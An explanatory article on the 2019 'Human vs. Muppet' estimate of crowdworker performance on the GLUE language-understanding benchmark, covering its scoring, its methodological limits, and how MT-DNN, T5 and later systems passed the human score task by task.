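# "Human vs. Muppet": The 2019 Estimate of Human Performance on the GLUE Benchmark

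## What GLUE tested and how it was scored

In *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), Nangia and Bowman of New York University estimated how well people do on the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a set of nine English reading tasks that researchers use to score language software. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, to take the test, and estimated the human score at 87.1 out of 100. A Microsoft system passed that in June 2019 with a score of 87.6. Both scores are averages over quite different tasks, so they are hard to interpret without knowing what the tasks are and how they are marked.

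GLUE dates from April 2018. Bowman built it with Alex Wang and four others at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Bowman thought in late 2017 that computers still read poorly, and he wanted a way to measure real comprehension. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, wrote that most programs of the day handled a single task and did badly on text unlike their training data. They argued that a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) covering many tasks, some with little training data, would favour programs that carried knowledge of English from one task to another.

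GLUE was also meant to give researchers from outside the field a single score on problems that specialists cared about. In a later talk, *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?*, Bowman (2020) recalled that these researchers were increasingly testing new methods on language tasks, some of which were no longer open problems.

### The nine tasks

The builders made the main benchmark entirely from existing datasets that the field already regarded as hard and interesting. They recast two of these, QNLI and WNLI, to fit a common format in which a system reads one sentence or a pair of sentences and gives a short answer. The answer the dataset counts as correct is called the gold label.

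| Task | What the reader must decide | Metric | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is this a grammatical English sentence? | Matthews correlation | 8,500 |
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | Accuracy | 67,000 |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do these two sentences from the news mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 3,700 |
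| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | How alike in meaning are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Pearson and Spearman correlations | 7,000 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Are these two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | Accuracy and F1 | 364,000 |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy on two test sections | 393,000 |
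| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | Does this sentence from Wikipedia answer this question? | Accuracy | 108,000 |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does the first text entail the second? | Accuracy | 2,500 |
| WNLI (Winograd NLI) | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | Accuracy | 634 |

One of the two MNLI sections contains text from genres that also occur in the training data, and the other contains text from genres that do not. QNLI was released twice because a program could treat the first version as an easier task than the builders had intended. The GLUE paper lists 105,000 training examples for QNLI, while Nangia and Bowman list 108,000.

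Many of these tasks involve entailment. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first should therefore accept the second. In an RTE item that Bowman used in the same talk, the text reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Reeve did fall from a horse in 1995, but the text does not mention it, so the gold label is no entailment, and a person who answers from memory of the accident gets the item wrong.

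WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd and written by hand to defeat simple statistical methods. Winograd's original example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", with a second version that replaces "feared" with "advocated". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. The grammar is identical, so a reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell who is meant. To turn such a puzzle into an entailment item, the GLUE builders replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn. With "feared", the sentence entails that the councilmen feared violence, but not that the demonstrators did. The WNLI test items are new puzzles of this kind, based on passages from fiction, that the challenge's creators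 shared privately.

Nobody had published the gold labels of the test set for four of the nine tasks (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI), so a team ran its system on the test questions, uploaded the answers to GLUE's website, and received its scores and a place on a public leaderboard. The site accepted only two submissions a day from each user to prevent teams from working out the hidden labels by trial and error.

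### From nine scores to one

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the gold label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of pairs the system calls paraphrases that really are, and recall, the share of real paraphrases it finds. The Matthews correlation measures how closely a system's yes-or-no answers track the gold labels, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the level of uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. In STS-B, systems give a number instead of a label, so its two metrics are correlations with human ratings. Pearson's uses the ratings themselves, and Spearman's uses their rank order.

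GLUE's builders used other metrics besides accuracy because in some datasets one answer is much more common than the other. In MRPC, 68 percent of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would be 68 percent accurate. CoLA is scored by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a program that always gives the same answer. Two of the systems that Wang and colleagues tried at launch scored exactly 0.0 on it. GLUE multiplies every metric by 100 to put them all on the same scale, so a CoLA score is easy to mistake for a percentage. A score of 60 means a correlation of 0.60, not that the system judged 60 percent of the sentences correctly.

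The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores. Where a task has two metrics, the site averages those first:

GLUE score = (CoLA + SST-2 + MRPC + STS-B + QQP + MNLI + QNLI + RTE + WNLI) / 9

A gain of 9 points on any one task thus adds 1 point overall. The equal weights reflect no judgment about which tasks matter most. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept the rule in *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE, and explained that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently.

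The tasks differ in size, however, with 146 test items in WNLI and 391,000 in QQP. Thirteen more correct answers on WNLI raise a system's GLUE score by about a point, but the same gain on QQP takes roughly 35,000 more correct answers.

### BERT and fine-tuning

The best system that Wang and colleagues tested at launch scored 70.0, and they concluded that solving GLUE was beyond the methods of the time. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June 2018. In October, Google's *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reported 80.5.

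The first of BERT's two training stages, pretraining, needs no labelled examples. It uses about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15 percent of the words (strictly, word fragments) at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network's parameters, 340 million in the larger version, to better predict the originals. Quanta gives the example of George Bush "was [blank] in Connecticut in 1946", where the missing word is "born". BERT uses the words on both sides of the gap, whereas earlier language models such as GPT read only from left to right. Pretraining also trains BERT to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source or came from somewhere else.

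The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the pretrained network further on the labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues added a single small output layer for the possible answers, then adjusted all the parameters in three passes over the task's training set. Each task gets its own fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in their paper. But it depends on labelled data, and the QQP copy of BERT trained on 364,000 question pairs with their gold labels before it was tested.

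BERT's score also shows how the averaging works in practice. With paired metrics averaged, its results were:

| CoLA | SST-2 | MRPC | STS-B | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.5 | 94.9 | 87.35 | 87.05 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 70.1 | 65.1 |

These add up to 724.7, and a ninth of that is 80.5. The last figure, 65.1 on WNLI, is what a program earns by answering "not entailed" every time, because about 65 percent of the test items carry that label. None of the launch systems did better, and many teams submitted that constant answer. GPT had scored 53.4 on WNLI, so roughly 1.3 of the 7.7 points by which BERT beat GPT came from a task on which BERT showed no skill. Devlin and colleagues called the WNLI data problematic and left it out of the average in their results table, which is why that table shows 82.1 for the same system. BERT earned the rest of its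 lead by beating GPT on every other task, with margins of about 15 points on CoLA and 14 on RTE, two of the tasks with little training data.

### The Muppets

The "Muppet" in the human study's title refers to the fashion for naming language models after *Sesame Street* characters. According to The Batch's *Inside AI's Muppet Empire*, it began with the Allen Institute for AI's ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). Google's researchers followed with BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), named in acknowledgement of ELMo, and others continued the joke. In February 2019, *Contextualized Muppet Embeddings*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, predicted that ERNiE, GRoVEr and KERMiT would come next. Ignoring capitalisation, all three names appear in The Batch's list of actual models.

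Nangia and Bowman compare their crowdworkers with BERT and with a stronger system they call BigBird, a name that can mislead a present-day reader. For BigBird they cite *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), in which Liu, He and colleagues at Microsoft call the system MT-DNN. It is a version of BERT that trains on all the GLUE tasks together before the usual fine-tuning on each one. The scores confirm that BigBird is MT-DNN. Nangia and Bowman's earlier draft of *Human vs. Muppet* gives BigBird 82.9 overall, with the same task scores that Liu and colleagues published for MT-DNN in February 2019, except on QNLI, where the draft has 94.9 and Microsoft 93.1. Because the overall score averages nine tasks, that difference accounts for the gap between 82.9 and Microsoft's published 82.7.

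The final version gives BigBird's score as 83.9, although one sentence in the introduction still has the old 82.9. The new figures are close to those of an improved MT-DNN that scored 83.7 on 1 April 2019. *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019) describes that model. Google's Big Bird is a different system, which *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) introduced more than a year later to process much longer texts.

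### Why the benchmark needed a human score

When GLUE launched, its only human score was for a diagnostic set, not for the nine tasks. GLUE's builders wrote this set of 1,100 entailment examples to show which features of language a system handles badly, and it does not count towards the GLUE score. Six language-processing researchers labelled a sample of 100 examples and averaged 0.80 on a three-way version of the Matthews correlation. The best system at launch scored 0.28.

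The main tasks had no comparable estimate of human performance, probably because nobody saw a need for one while the best system scored 70 and GLUE's builders described the benchmark as out of reach. BERT changed that within six months. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that BERT's scores on many tasks were close to what researchers had thought was the limit.

Nobody had measured the highest score attainable on GLUE. A system at 80.5 is 19.5 points short of a perfect score, but some of those points may be unattainable, since careful readers can disagree with a gold label. Researchers wanted to know the headroom, the gap between the best system's score and the highest score thought to be attainable. GLUE could go on measuring progress for years if the headroom was large, but the field would soon need a harder test if it was small. Nangia and Bowman had reason to suspect it was small. Systems built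 on BERT had come very close to the human score on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, and BERT had already outperformed individual expert annotators on SWAG, a test of common-sense inference.

The papers that introduced some of the GLUE datasets reported human performance, but their methods varied too much to average the results into a GLUE score. For example, papers on the RTE competitions reported how often annotators agreed with one another, which ranged from 80 percent in the first competition to 97 percent in the fifth. A human GLUE score required the same procedure for all nine tasks.

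Bowman and Nangia added their estimate of human performance to the leaderboard in February 2019, some months before the final version of their paper. When Liu and colleagues copied the standings on 25 February, the human score was already listed as 87.1, 4.4 points above their own system's score.

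## How Nangia and Bowman measured human performance

Nangia and Bowman used the same procedure for all nine tasks. They recruited workers through Hybrid, a piecework website similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They gave the workers a short practice session on a task, then paid them to label a random sample of its test questions.

### Practice and labelling

In the practice session, each worker read brief instructions and answered 20 examples from the task's development set, which is labelled data that researchers set aside for checking their systems. Each page had five examples and a "Show" button at the bottom that revealed the gold labels and marked the worker's mistakes in red. Workers had to get at least 65 percent right to go on to the main task. But the platform could not stop them from changing their answers after pressing the button, so the pass mark did little more than encourage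 a reasonable effort. Workers earned an average of $7.60 an hour for practice and about $17 an hour for the main task.

The instructions explained the labels and gave an example or two. Workers on CoLA decided whether the speaker of a sentence was a native speaker of English, and were told to mark sentences such as "Sue gave to Bill a book" as incorrect. Each task also had a page of frequently asked questions, some of which contained hints about the answers. According to NYU's *RTE FAQ*, the two labels were equally common, and workers who chose one of them most of the time should think again. NYU's *WNLI FAQ* said that "incorrect" was the more common answer. These hints probably made little difference. A worker who answered "incorrect" every time would score about 65 on WNLI, and on a task like RTE a fine-tuned system can learn the same information from its training labels.

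For the main phase, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 random test examples per task, except for WNLI, where they used 145, nearly the whole test set. Five different workers labelled each example, giving about 20,700 labels in total. The majority vote became the human answer. MNLI has three possible labels, so votes can tie. About 2 percent did, and the researchers chose whichever tied label was more frequent in the development set. For STS-B, where the answers are ratings, they averaged the five. They could not upload a partial set of answers to the leaderboard, so they sent theirs privately to GLUE's organisers for scoring.

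### The scores

The table gives both metrics where a task has two. The last column compares their averages.

| Task | Human | BERT | BigBird | Human lead over BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 2.2 |
| MRPC | 80.8 / 86.3 | 85.4 / 89.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 | −6.1 |
| STS-B | 92.7 / 92.6 | 87.6 / 86.5 | 89.5 / 89.0 | 3.4 |
| QQP | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.3 / 72.1 | 89.6 / 72.7 | −11.2 |
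| MNLI | 92.0 / 92.8 | 86.7 / 85.9 | 87.9 / 87.4 | 4.8 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | −4.6 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 8.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 30.8 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** | **3.2** |

People led both systems on six of the nine tasks, but their overall lead over BigBird depends entirely on WNLI, where a 30.8-point advantage adds 3.4 points to their average. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averages 86.2 and people average 85.9. That small difference may not be real, because the workers were tested on the original version of QNLI and BigBird was tested on the revised version, on which BERT scored 1.6 points higher.

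### What "conservative" means

Nangia and Bowman call 87.1 a conservative estimate because people with more training or expertise should be able to match or beat it. Wang and colleagues likewise describe it as non-expert performance. Nangia and Bowman's main evidence that the estimate is conservative comes from CoLA and QQP.

On CoLA, which is scored by Matthews correlation, the crowd scored 66.4. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) had given 200 CoLA sentences to five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, whose majority vote scored 71.3. Nangia and Bowman attribute the 4.9-point difference to expertise. That is plausible, but the students judged different sentences from the crowd, and the sample was small. Their vote matched CoLA's labels 87 percent of the time, and with 200 sentences that figure has a margin of error of nearly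 5 points. At this level, a point of accuracy is worth about two points of Matthews correlation, so the difference could easily be chance.

The 71.3 figure is uncertain. In *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt and Bowman (2019) repeat the earlier paper's figure of 69.7 for the average student but give 76.1 for the majority vote, without explaining the change. If 76.1 is right, the experts outscored the crowd by almost 10 points.

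QQP is the better evidence. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched its gold labels, and they print 25 random pairs to show why. The dataset labels "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as equivalent. It labels "Which European countries provide mostly free university education to Indian citizen?" and "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" as not equivalent. One question is narrower than the other in both pairs, and it is hard to think of a simple rule that accepts the first pair and rejects the second.

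Much of BERT's 9-point lead in accuracy probably came from having 364,000 examples from which to infer the rule, compared with the workers' 20. People who had studied a few thousand labelled pairs would surely have done better, but they would have been learning the labellers' habits, which is not quite the same as getting better at understanding questions.

### Majority votes and individual workers

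The voting rule makes it harder to call the estimate "conservative", because a majority vote cancels out mistakes that only one or two of the five workers make. If each worker is right 83 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 96 percent of the time. The score of 87.1 therefore measures groups of five people voting, and the paper gives no scores for individual workers.

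Results from a later benchmark, *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021), suggest that majority voting could have raised the human scores substantially. Mukherjee and colleagues followed a similar procedure but averaged the scores of three individual workers. After 20 practice examples, their workers averaged 83.0 on SST-2 and 78.6 on MNLI, while Nangia and Bowman's majority votes had scored 97.8 and about 92. Mukherjee and colleagues call majority voting the most notable difference between the two studies. If workers made mistakes independently, majority voting would explain nearly all of the gap, since the majority vote of five such workers would score about 96 on SST-2 and 93 on MNLI.

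Real mistakes are not independent, because people tend to get the same items wrong. The five linguists matched CoLA's labels 86.1 percent of the time individually and 87 percent by majority vote. *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart to CoLA, reports 75.9 percent for individual crowdworkers and 79.5 percent for their majority vote on sentences from its main sources. So voting may have added between about one point and more than ten, depending on the task. Five better-trained people voting together would probably score above 87.1, but a single typical worker might well score below it.

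### When all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman also wanted to know how much their imprecise instructions had lowered the workers' scores. They recalculated the scores using only the examples on which all five workers had given the same answer. This removed examples for which the instructions were unclear, but also examples that people find hard. To separate the two effects, they had BERT scored on the same subset, with the consent of its developers. BERT had learned the tasks from large training sets, without the instructions, so they reasoned that its score should rise only because hard examples had been removed.

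People scored 93.7 on this subset and BERT scored 83.5. The gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, an increase of 3.6, although Nangia and Bowman give 3.1 in the text. On MRPC, people overtook BERT, 90.2 to 88.9 in accuracy. On QQP, they still trailed, but by 3.1 points of accuracy instead of 8.9. The researchers think the gains on these two tasks support the view that vague guidelines had lowered the workers' scores.

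The comparison favours people, however, because the examples are chosen by whether human workers agree on them. When workers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so dropping those examples removes many human errors, whatever their cause. If five workers are each right 83 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, as in the earlier example, they are almost certain to be right when all five agree on a yes-or-no question, even though neither their instructions nor their skill has improved. Choosing the examples on which five separately trained copies of BERT agree would favour BERT in the same way. Nangia and Bowman also do not report how many examples were left in each task.

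WNLI also distorts the result slightly, widening the overall gap by about 0.6 points. BERT's score there fell from 65.1 to 59.3, presumably because BERT gives the same answer every time and that answer is right less often in the subset.

Even when all five workers agreed about a QQP pair, their answer differed from the gold label about one time in ten. Five people seldom make the same careless mistake, so the workers were probably applying different rules from those used to label the dataset.

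### BERT with fewer examples

The workers had seen only 20 labelled examples of each task. Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT again on at most 5,000, 1,000 and 500 examples per task to bring its training closer to the workers'. The table shows the GLUE score and the results for four of the tasks. It gives only accuracy for MRPC and QQP, and only the first of the two test sections for MNLI.

| Labelled examples per task | GLUE score | MRPC | QQP | MNLI | QNLI |
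|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full training set | 80.5 | 85.4 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| BERT, 5,000 | 75.8 | 85.4 | 82.2 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| BERT, 1,000 | 70.7 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 66.5 | 86.6 |
| BERT, 500 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Workers, 20 | 87.1 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 91.2 |

With 1,000 training examples or fewer, BERT scores lower than the workers on all nine tasks, including the three on which it had scored higher. Cutting the training set to 500 examples lowers BERT's score by 25 points on MNLI but only 7 on QNLI, perhaps partly because both the QNLI sentences and much of BERT's pretraining text come from Wikipedia. The RTE results also show how much BERT depends on labelled examples. RTE and MNLI are much the same kind of task, and people do about equally well on both, but the fully trained BERT scores 16 points lower on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples to MNLI's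 393,000.

This experiment reduces only the difference in the number of labelled examples, and BERT's 500 are still 25 times as many as the workers had. The workers also had written instructions, while BERT had to learn each task from labelled examples. There is no obvious way to compare the workers' lifetime of English and everyday knowledge with BERT's 3.3 billion words of pretraining. Nangia and Bowman also kept the training settings that BERT's developers had reported, which may not suit a training set of 500. The results do show that BERT, trained in the usual way, needed thousands of labelled examples to do what people did after 20.

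Mukherjee and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving people and models the same examples. After fine-tuning on 20 examples, the larger BERT scored 28.2 on MNLI, no better than guessing among three labels, and 55.5 on SST-2. A different fine-tuning method, which presents the task as filling in missing words, as in BERT's original training, raised those scores to 43.7 and 78.2. The workers still scored higher, at 78.6 and 83.0, but the second method closed most of the gap on SST-2.

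### Sampling error

The paper gives no error bars, so the margins here are our own calculation. When people answer n randomly chosen questions and get a share p of them right, the standard error of p is

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95 percent margin is about twice that. On RTE, with p = 0.936 and n = 500, the standard error is 0.011, so the human score of 93.6 is accurate to about 2 points either way. On QQP, with an accuracy of 0.804, the margin is about 3.5 points.

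The workers' deficit on QQP is far too large to be an accident of which questions they got, but their lead on CoLA could be one. According to the abstract, the workers "robustly outperform" the best system on six tasks, but on CoLA they lead BigBird by only 1.0 point, and the margin of error for a Matthews correlation from 500 sentences is several points. It is also unclear whether BERT beats people on QNLI, where it leads by 1.5 points and the margin of error is 2.5. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel in the overall score of 87.1, which has a margin of error of about 1 point by a rough calculation.

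This accounts only for chance in the selection of test questions. A different group of workers might also have scored differently. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, three workers who had practised on 30 MNLI examples averaged 69.4, while another three who had practised on only 20 of those examples averaged 78.6. More practice is unlikely to have made people worse, so most of the difference probably comes from who the workers were. Nangia and Bowman do not say how many people took part in their study, so this source of error cannot be estimated.

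### Objections to human baselines

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues argue that human baselines in this field are unreliable. They focus on SQuAD and on SuperGLUE, which reuses Nangia and Bowman's RTE score of 93.6.

On RTE, for example, the workers labelled 500 of the 3,000 test items, while the systems labelled all of them. Nangia and Bowman chose the 500 at random, so the human score is less precise but not biased towards either side. The objection that people and systems take different tests is more serious for the SuperGLUE tasks on which people labelled only 100 items, where the margin of error on a score of 90 is about 6 points.

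Declerck and colleagues are also concerned about low pay. One of SuperGLUE's human scores came from workers who earned $3.60 an hour, and they suspect this is partly why the systems beat the workers so easily. Another came from annotators whose pay nobody reported. They also criticise SuperGLUE for using majority votes on most tasks but the average of individual scores on another. Both criticisms mostly don't apply to Nangia and Bowman, who report what they paid and treated all nine tasks alike, except that they averaged the ratings in STS-B.

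Declerck and colleagues complain that benchmark builders often leave out who the annotators were and what instructions they received. Nangia and Bowman put the instructions for every task online and describe the practice session, the pass mark and the voting rule, but they don't report the workers' nationality, education or first language. This omission matters for CoLA, where workers had to judge whether a sentence sounded like a native speaker's.

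More recent guidelines would require this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and a measure of statistical uncertainty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes drawing human baselines from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and giving them the same instructions and examples as the AI system. Nangia and Bowman tested whoever took the job on Hybrid and passed the practice session. On MNLI, those people had seen 20 examples, while BERT was trained on 393,000.

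## How language models passed the human score

BERT already outscored people on two GLUE tasks, MRPC and QQP, when the human score went onto the leaderboard in February 2019. A Microsoft system overtook the human average on 6 June 2019. By January 2022 the best model average was 91.3, but none of the leading systems outscored people on all nine tasks.

### MT-DNN and the human average

On 24 May 2019 the best system still trailed people by 3.2 points, entirely because of WNLI. According to Microsoft, researchers widely believed that improving the WNLI score was the way to reach the human average. Microsoft's MT-DNN team built a separate WNLI model, which He, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning*.

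Wang and colleagues explain that a system that memorises WNLI's small training set can do worse than chance on the development set, because training sentences often reappear there with a different noun and the opposite label. Pengcheng He and colleagues instead trained on 1,322 sentences from another collection of pronoun puzzles, each with one right and one wrong candidate for the pronoun. They used WNLI's labelled examples only for development.

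They also reversed GLUE's conversion of the puzzles into yes-or-no questions. One WNLI sentence reads "The cookstove was warming the kitchen, and the lamplight made it seem even warmer." It comes with three separate hypotheses, in which the lamplight makes the cookstove, the kitchen or the lamplight itself seem warmer. A string-matching program identified which noun had replaced the pronoun in each hypothesis and merged the three items into one question with three possible answers. This is easier than the yes-or-no version the crowdworkers got, because a system can compare the candidates and choose the best one.

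The model scores each candidate in two ways and averages the results:

score = ½ × (P_fill + P_match)

P_fill is the probability that the candidate's words fill the gap left by the pronoun, averaged over those words. BERT learns a similar task in pretraining. P_match is the probability that the pronoun and candidate refer to the same thing, based on the similarity of the network's internal representations of them. The two parts make different mistakes. In one puzzle, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to "get it repaired". P_fill is correctly higher for the roof, because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. P_fill fails on the puzzle about the councilmen and the demonstrators, because either group could advocate violence, but P_match gives the right answer.

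A single version of this model scored 83.6 on WNLI, compared with 71.9 for the best earlier system in the paper. He and colleagues then took a majority vote over the model's predictions from the last six rounds of training, which scored 89.0. Out of 146 test items, that is 130 correct answers, up from 95 for the constant answer. The effect on the GLUE score was

(89.0 − 65.1) / 9 = 23.9 / 9 ≈ 2.7 points.

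MT-DNN's new average was 87.6. Without the gain on WNLI, it would have been about 84.9, more than two points below the human score. MT-DNN also needed the roughly 1.2 points from other improvements since April to pass that score. With the single model's 83.6 on WNLI instead of the ensemble's vote, the average would have been about 87.0, just short of the human score. Using a vote seems fair, since the human answers were also majority votes.

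The winning margin of half a point is about what seven correct WNLI answers add to a GLUE score, and it is smaller than the sampling error in the human score. Synced's *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score* (2019) wrongly gave the human score as 85.1, which made the lead look five times as large.

### Later systems

The average score soon rose clearly above the human score. The system in *XLNet* (2019) scored 88.4 in early July 2019, and the one in *RoBERTa* (2019) reached 88.5 soon afterwards. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and was trained by the same fill-in-the-blank method, but on about ten times as much text. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, then scored 89.7. A new version of MT-DNN with only 356 million parameters beat it with 89.9, according to *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, a post by one of its developers. T5 later rose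 to 90.3.

Microsoft's DeBERTa had reached a GLUE score of 90.8 by January 2021. A year later, Vega v1, a system from the Chinese retailer JD.com, led with 91.3. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. In October 2022 Microsoft took first place again with T-ULRv6, a single model that handles many languages. Progress had slowed a great deal by then. The best score rose by almost 18 points in the 14 months after GLUE's launch, but by only 3.7 in the two and a half years after MT-DNN passed the human score.

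Some later gains came from using the pretraining text better. BERT learns only from the 15 percent of words that the training procedure selects. To train Vega v1, Zhong and colleagues shuffled 10 percent of the words in a sentence and replaced another 5 percent at random. The network learned from every word because it had to label each one as original, shuffled or replaced. In *METRO*, Bajaj, Xiong and colleagues (2022) used a second, smaller network to write plausible replacements, which became harder to spot as that network improved. Their model, which Microsoft entered on the leaderboard as T-NLRv5, scored 91.2 with about half as many parameters as T5.

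### Which tasks the lead came from

T5 beat the human score by 3.3 points. The table breaks this lead down by task and adds the best score among the leading systems on 1 January 2022. We calculated the figures from the leaderboard scores that Zhong and colleagues copied that day, averaging the two metrics for tasks that have two.

| Task | Human | T5 | T5's lead | Best score, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
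| QQP | 69.95 | 82.85 | +12.9 | 83.9 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 91.6 | +8.05 | 93.55 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 96.9 | +5.7 | 99.2 |
| CoLA | 66.4 | 71.6 | +5.2 | 75.5 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 92.95 | +0.3 | 93.5 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 97.5 | −0.3 | 97.9 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 92.05 | −0.35 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 92.8 | −0.8 | 94.1 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 94.5 | −1.4 | 97.9 |
| **GLUE score** | **87.1** | **90.3** | **+3.3** | |

T5's entire lead comes from the first four tasks, which add 3.5 points to the gap in GLUE score, while the other five reduce it by 0.3. T5 and the crowd workers scored about the same on those five tasks, where every difference is small enough to have come from which questions the workers happened to get.

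QQP and MRPC account for about 70 percent of T5's lead, and vague instructions probably lowered the workers' scores on both tasks. Without QQP, T5 still leads by 2.0 points on the remaining eight tasks. Without MRPC as well, it leads by 1.2 points on seven.

On QNLI, many leaderboard systems also performed a different task from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers judged one sentence at a time, while these systems compared several candidate sentences for the same question and accepted only one. *RoBERTa* describes a task-specific method as necessary for a competitive score. *XLNet* reports using ranking for the test submission, but gives a development-set result from ordinary classification so that the comparison with BERT is fair.

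A single RoBERTa model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scored 94.7 on the QNLI development set, while the team's leaderboard entry scored 98.9 on the test set. That 4.2-point difference adds almost half a point to the GLUE score, a third of RoBERTa's lead over the human score. Some of the gain must have come from combining several models, as the leaderboard entry did.

Other techniques were closer to the transfer between tasks that GLUE's builders had hoped to encourage. For RTE, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned their model first on MNLI and then on RTE. Bajaj and colleagues did the same, but added two more entailment datasets to MNLI. This extra training probably accounts for much of the rise in RTE scores from BERT's 70.1 to above 90.

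### All nine tasks

Two teams announced that they had matched or exceeded human performance on the hardest remaining tasks, but they named different tasks. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* presents T-NLRv5 as the first system to reach human parity on MNLI and RTE, which it calls the last two GLUE tasks where no system had done so. Zhong and colleagues wrote that Vega v1 was the first to exceed human performance on SST-2 and WNLI.

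The two claims are partly compatible, because parity only requires a tie. Baidu's ERNIE tied the human scores on SST-2 and WNLI. But Zhong and colleagues' table also lists DeBERTa + CLEVER with 96.6 on WNLI, above the human 95.9, so Vega v1 was probably not the first to beat people on that task.

The leading systems had now collectively beaten the human score on every task, if the two MNLI sections are averaged, but no single system had beaten it on all nine. T-NLRv5 was ahead on seven tasks, tied on WNLI and 0.2 points behind on SST-2. Vega v1 was also ahead on seven, but behind on MNLI and RTE.

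These last margins are tiny. Vega v1 leads on SST-2 by 97.9 to 97.8, but one more correct answer out of 500 would have put the crowd ahead. On RTE, T-NLRv5 leads by 94.1 to 93.6, and the crowd would have led with three more correct answers. On MNLI, T-NLRv5 averages 92.5 to the crowd's 92.4. It leads by 92.6 to 92.0 on the section with familiar genres, but the crowd still leads by 92.8 to 92.4 on the section with unfamiliar ones.

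Published model scores may never have passed that human score of 92.8. OpenCodePapers' *natural language inference on multinli*, a web page that collects published results and has entries up to December 2024, lists no score above 92.4 for the unfamiliar genres. This is weak evidence about what newer models can do, because developers had largely moved on to other tests by then and the difference is only 0.4 points.

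Vega v1 was trained on the WNLI test questions, but without their gold labels. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the training set and had it label the WNLI test items. They added those items and the predicted labels to the training data, fine-tuned the model again, and repeated the cycle until the results settled. The technique is common in machine-translation contests, but it adapts the system to the 146 items it will be scored on, whereas the crowdworkers had practised only on development examples. Vega's score of 97.9 amounts to 143 correct answers, three more than the systems that tied with people. The report does not show how much this technique contributed to the score.

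### SuperGLUE

Wang, Bowman, Nangia and their colleagues had started work on a replacement for GLUE before MT-DNN passed the human average. In *SuperGLUE* they wrote that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, since XLNet was 1.3 points above people overall and ahead on four tasks. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks, RTE and the Winograd puzzles, and predicted that the remaining gaps on both would be difficult to close. XLNet was then more than seven points behind people on RTE, but within months T5's first submission cut that gap to about one point.

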